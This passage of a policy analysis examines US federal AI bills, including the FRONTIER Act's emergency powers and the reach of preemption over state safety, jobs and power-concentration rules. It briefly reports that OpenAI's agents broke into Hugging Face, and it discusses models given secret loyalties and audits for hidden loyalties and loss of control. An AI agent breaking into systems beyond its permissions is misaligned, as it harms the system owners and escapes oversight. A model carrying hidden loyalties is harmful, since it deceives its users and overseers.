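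The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the single-incident requirement and the exemption for lawful federal activity. It adds help with cyber weapons to the listed risks. The official in charge could raise the thresholds for which companies it covers, but could not lower them or add new kinds of risk. As in New York, privately held developers would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent, and the bill adds anyone who owned that much in the previous five years.

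The FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing political power in its section on emergencies. In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and Bullock objects that the company got no due process. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, would have to follow a set procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary would have to give reasons, send Congress a copy of the order within three days and offer the developer a hearing. This would limit one way a president can pressure AI companies. It would probably not have prevented the Defense Department's action against Anthropic, because the department did not justify that action by citing an imminent catastrophe.

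The same section could also be abused. A first order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order followed. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not first ones. An order could also cut off particular people instead of the whole model. A president who wanted to hurt an uncooperative developer, or deny an opposition group a useful tool, would still need the secretary to state that a catastrophe was imminent. A loyal secretary might do so, and losing the tool for 45 days before an election could hurt the opposition group's campaign.

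Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Containment is important, but it concerns a harm that the bill already lists.

According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' draft would instead require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Courts sometimes extend a duty of care to new situations, but they could hardly extend a duty about catastrophic risks to unemployment.

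In a September 16 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, arguing that the companies' voluntary agreements would continue to fall short without federal rules. The groups did not ask for any duty concerning jobs or concentrated power, even though Common Cause, which campaigns for democracy, signed the letter. The White House reached its accord with the leading companies two weeks later. Basu's summary of the terms suggests that the companies will police themselves. If so, the accord gives displaced workers and legislators nothing to enforce.

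In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so this would be a good time to propose a disclosure rule on jobs or government contracts.

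Other bills outside AI safety law, such as the Senate bill on reporting layoffs, deal with parts of the excluded risks. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would ban distributing deceptive AI-generated recordings of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. Targeting distributors makes sense for that problem, but the bill would not help if an official used AI to decide which voters to investigate.

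### How federal law could widen the gaps

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. If it blocks state rules on a subject without adding federal ones, it creates the kind of gap that let AIG sell credit default swaps without effective regulation. The effect on the excluded risks would depend on the wording of the federal law.

The Great American AI Act would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Bullock explains that the draft's definition of development includes setting a model's training goals, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after a model is released, but Bullock expects courts to judge a law by what it does. In 2012, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk when they were slaughtered, because the ban effectively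 regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow.

By the same reasoning, a state probably could not ban the sale of models that were not audited for hidden loyalties before release, because developers could comply only by changing how they evaluate their models. It could still require employers to report layoffs, and it could probably tax AI companies. The draft would therefore leave states freer to act on jobs than on power concentration, where decisions inside the developer matter most.

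Bullock calls the draft the best federal plan so far for frontier safety but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. The main reason is that it would block state laws that would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more capable and riskier.

The more carefully drafted FRONTIER Act blocks new state duties for developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, getting outside audits of that work, and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the bill's targets. Because the bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, its limits on state disclosure and audit rules are narrow too. A state could still require developers to publish data on jobs, since job losses are not a catastrophic risk under the bill.

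This wording creates two problems. The ban on state incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they could cause a catastrophe. If a developer discovered that one of its engineers had given a model a secret loyalty, a state might be unable to make the company report it. A developer could also argue that an audit for hidden loyalties counts as an audit for loss of control, which the bill covers. Congress could solve both by adding a sentence that protects state laws on risks outside the federal definition. That sentence is more important now than it was in the earlier draft, because the FRONTIER Act's limits on states have no expiry date.

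The case for preemption is strongest when many states want similar information in different forms. If 20 states each required a separate $2 million annual audit, a developer would spend $40 million a year, which would hurt smaller companies most. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act's sponsors argue the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House goes further and calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate.

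State rules also raise a democratic objection. California has about 12 percent of the country's people, but a California rule on how a developer trains its models affects everyone who uses them, and voters in Ohio have no say in it. The objection is stronger for limits on what a model may do than for disclosure rules, because a report published in California does Ohioans almost no harm and may help them.

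So far, the state laws are fairly consistent. New York copied most of California's definitions, and a developer that meets the shorter of the two states' incident-reporting deadlines meets both. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches. Those experiments are especially valuable for the excluded risks because nobody yet knows which disclosures would be useful. If employers ignore one state's questions about automation, as they apparently did in New York, another state could ask better ones.

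As a reasonable compromise, Bullock proposes preempting state laws one issue at a time, and only where a strong federal rule replaces them. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than federal law even on issues it covers. That protects future state laws better but does less for a company that wants one set of rules.

The FRONTIER Act would still let states decide how they buy and use AI themselves. A state could refuse to buy agents from a developer that had not checked them for hidden loyalties, or require each agency to keep enough trained staff to work without its AI supplier for a month. Such rules would bind only companies that wanted the state's business, but a developer that audited its agents for one large state could give the results to other states at almost no extra cost.
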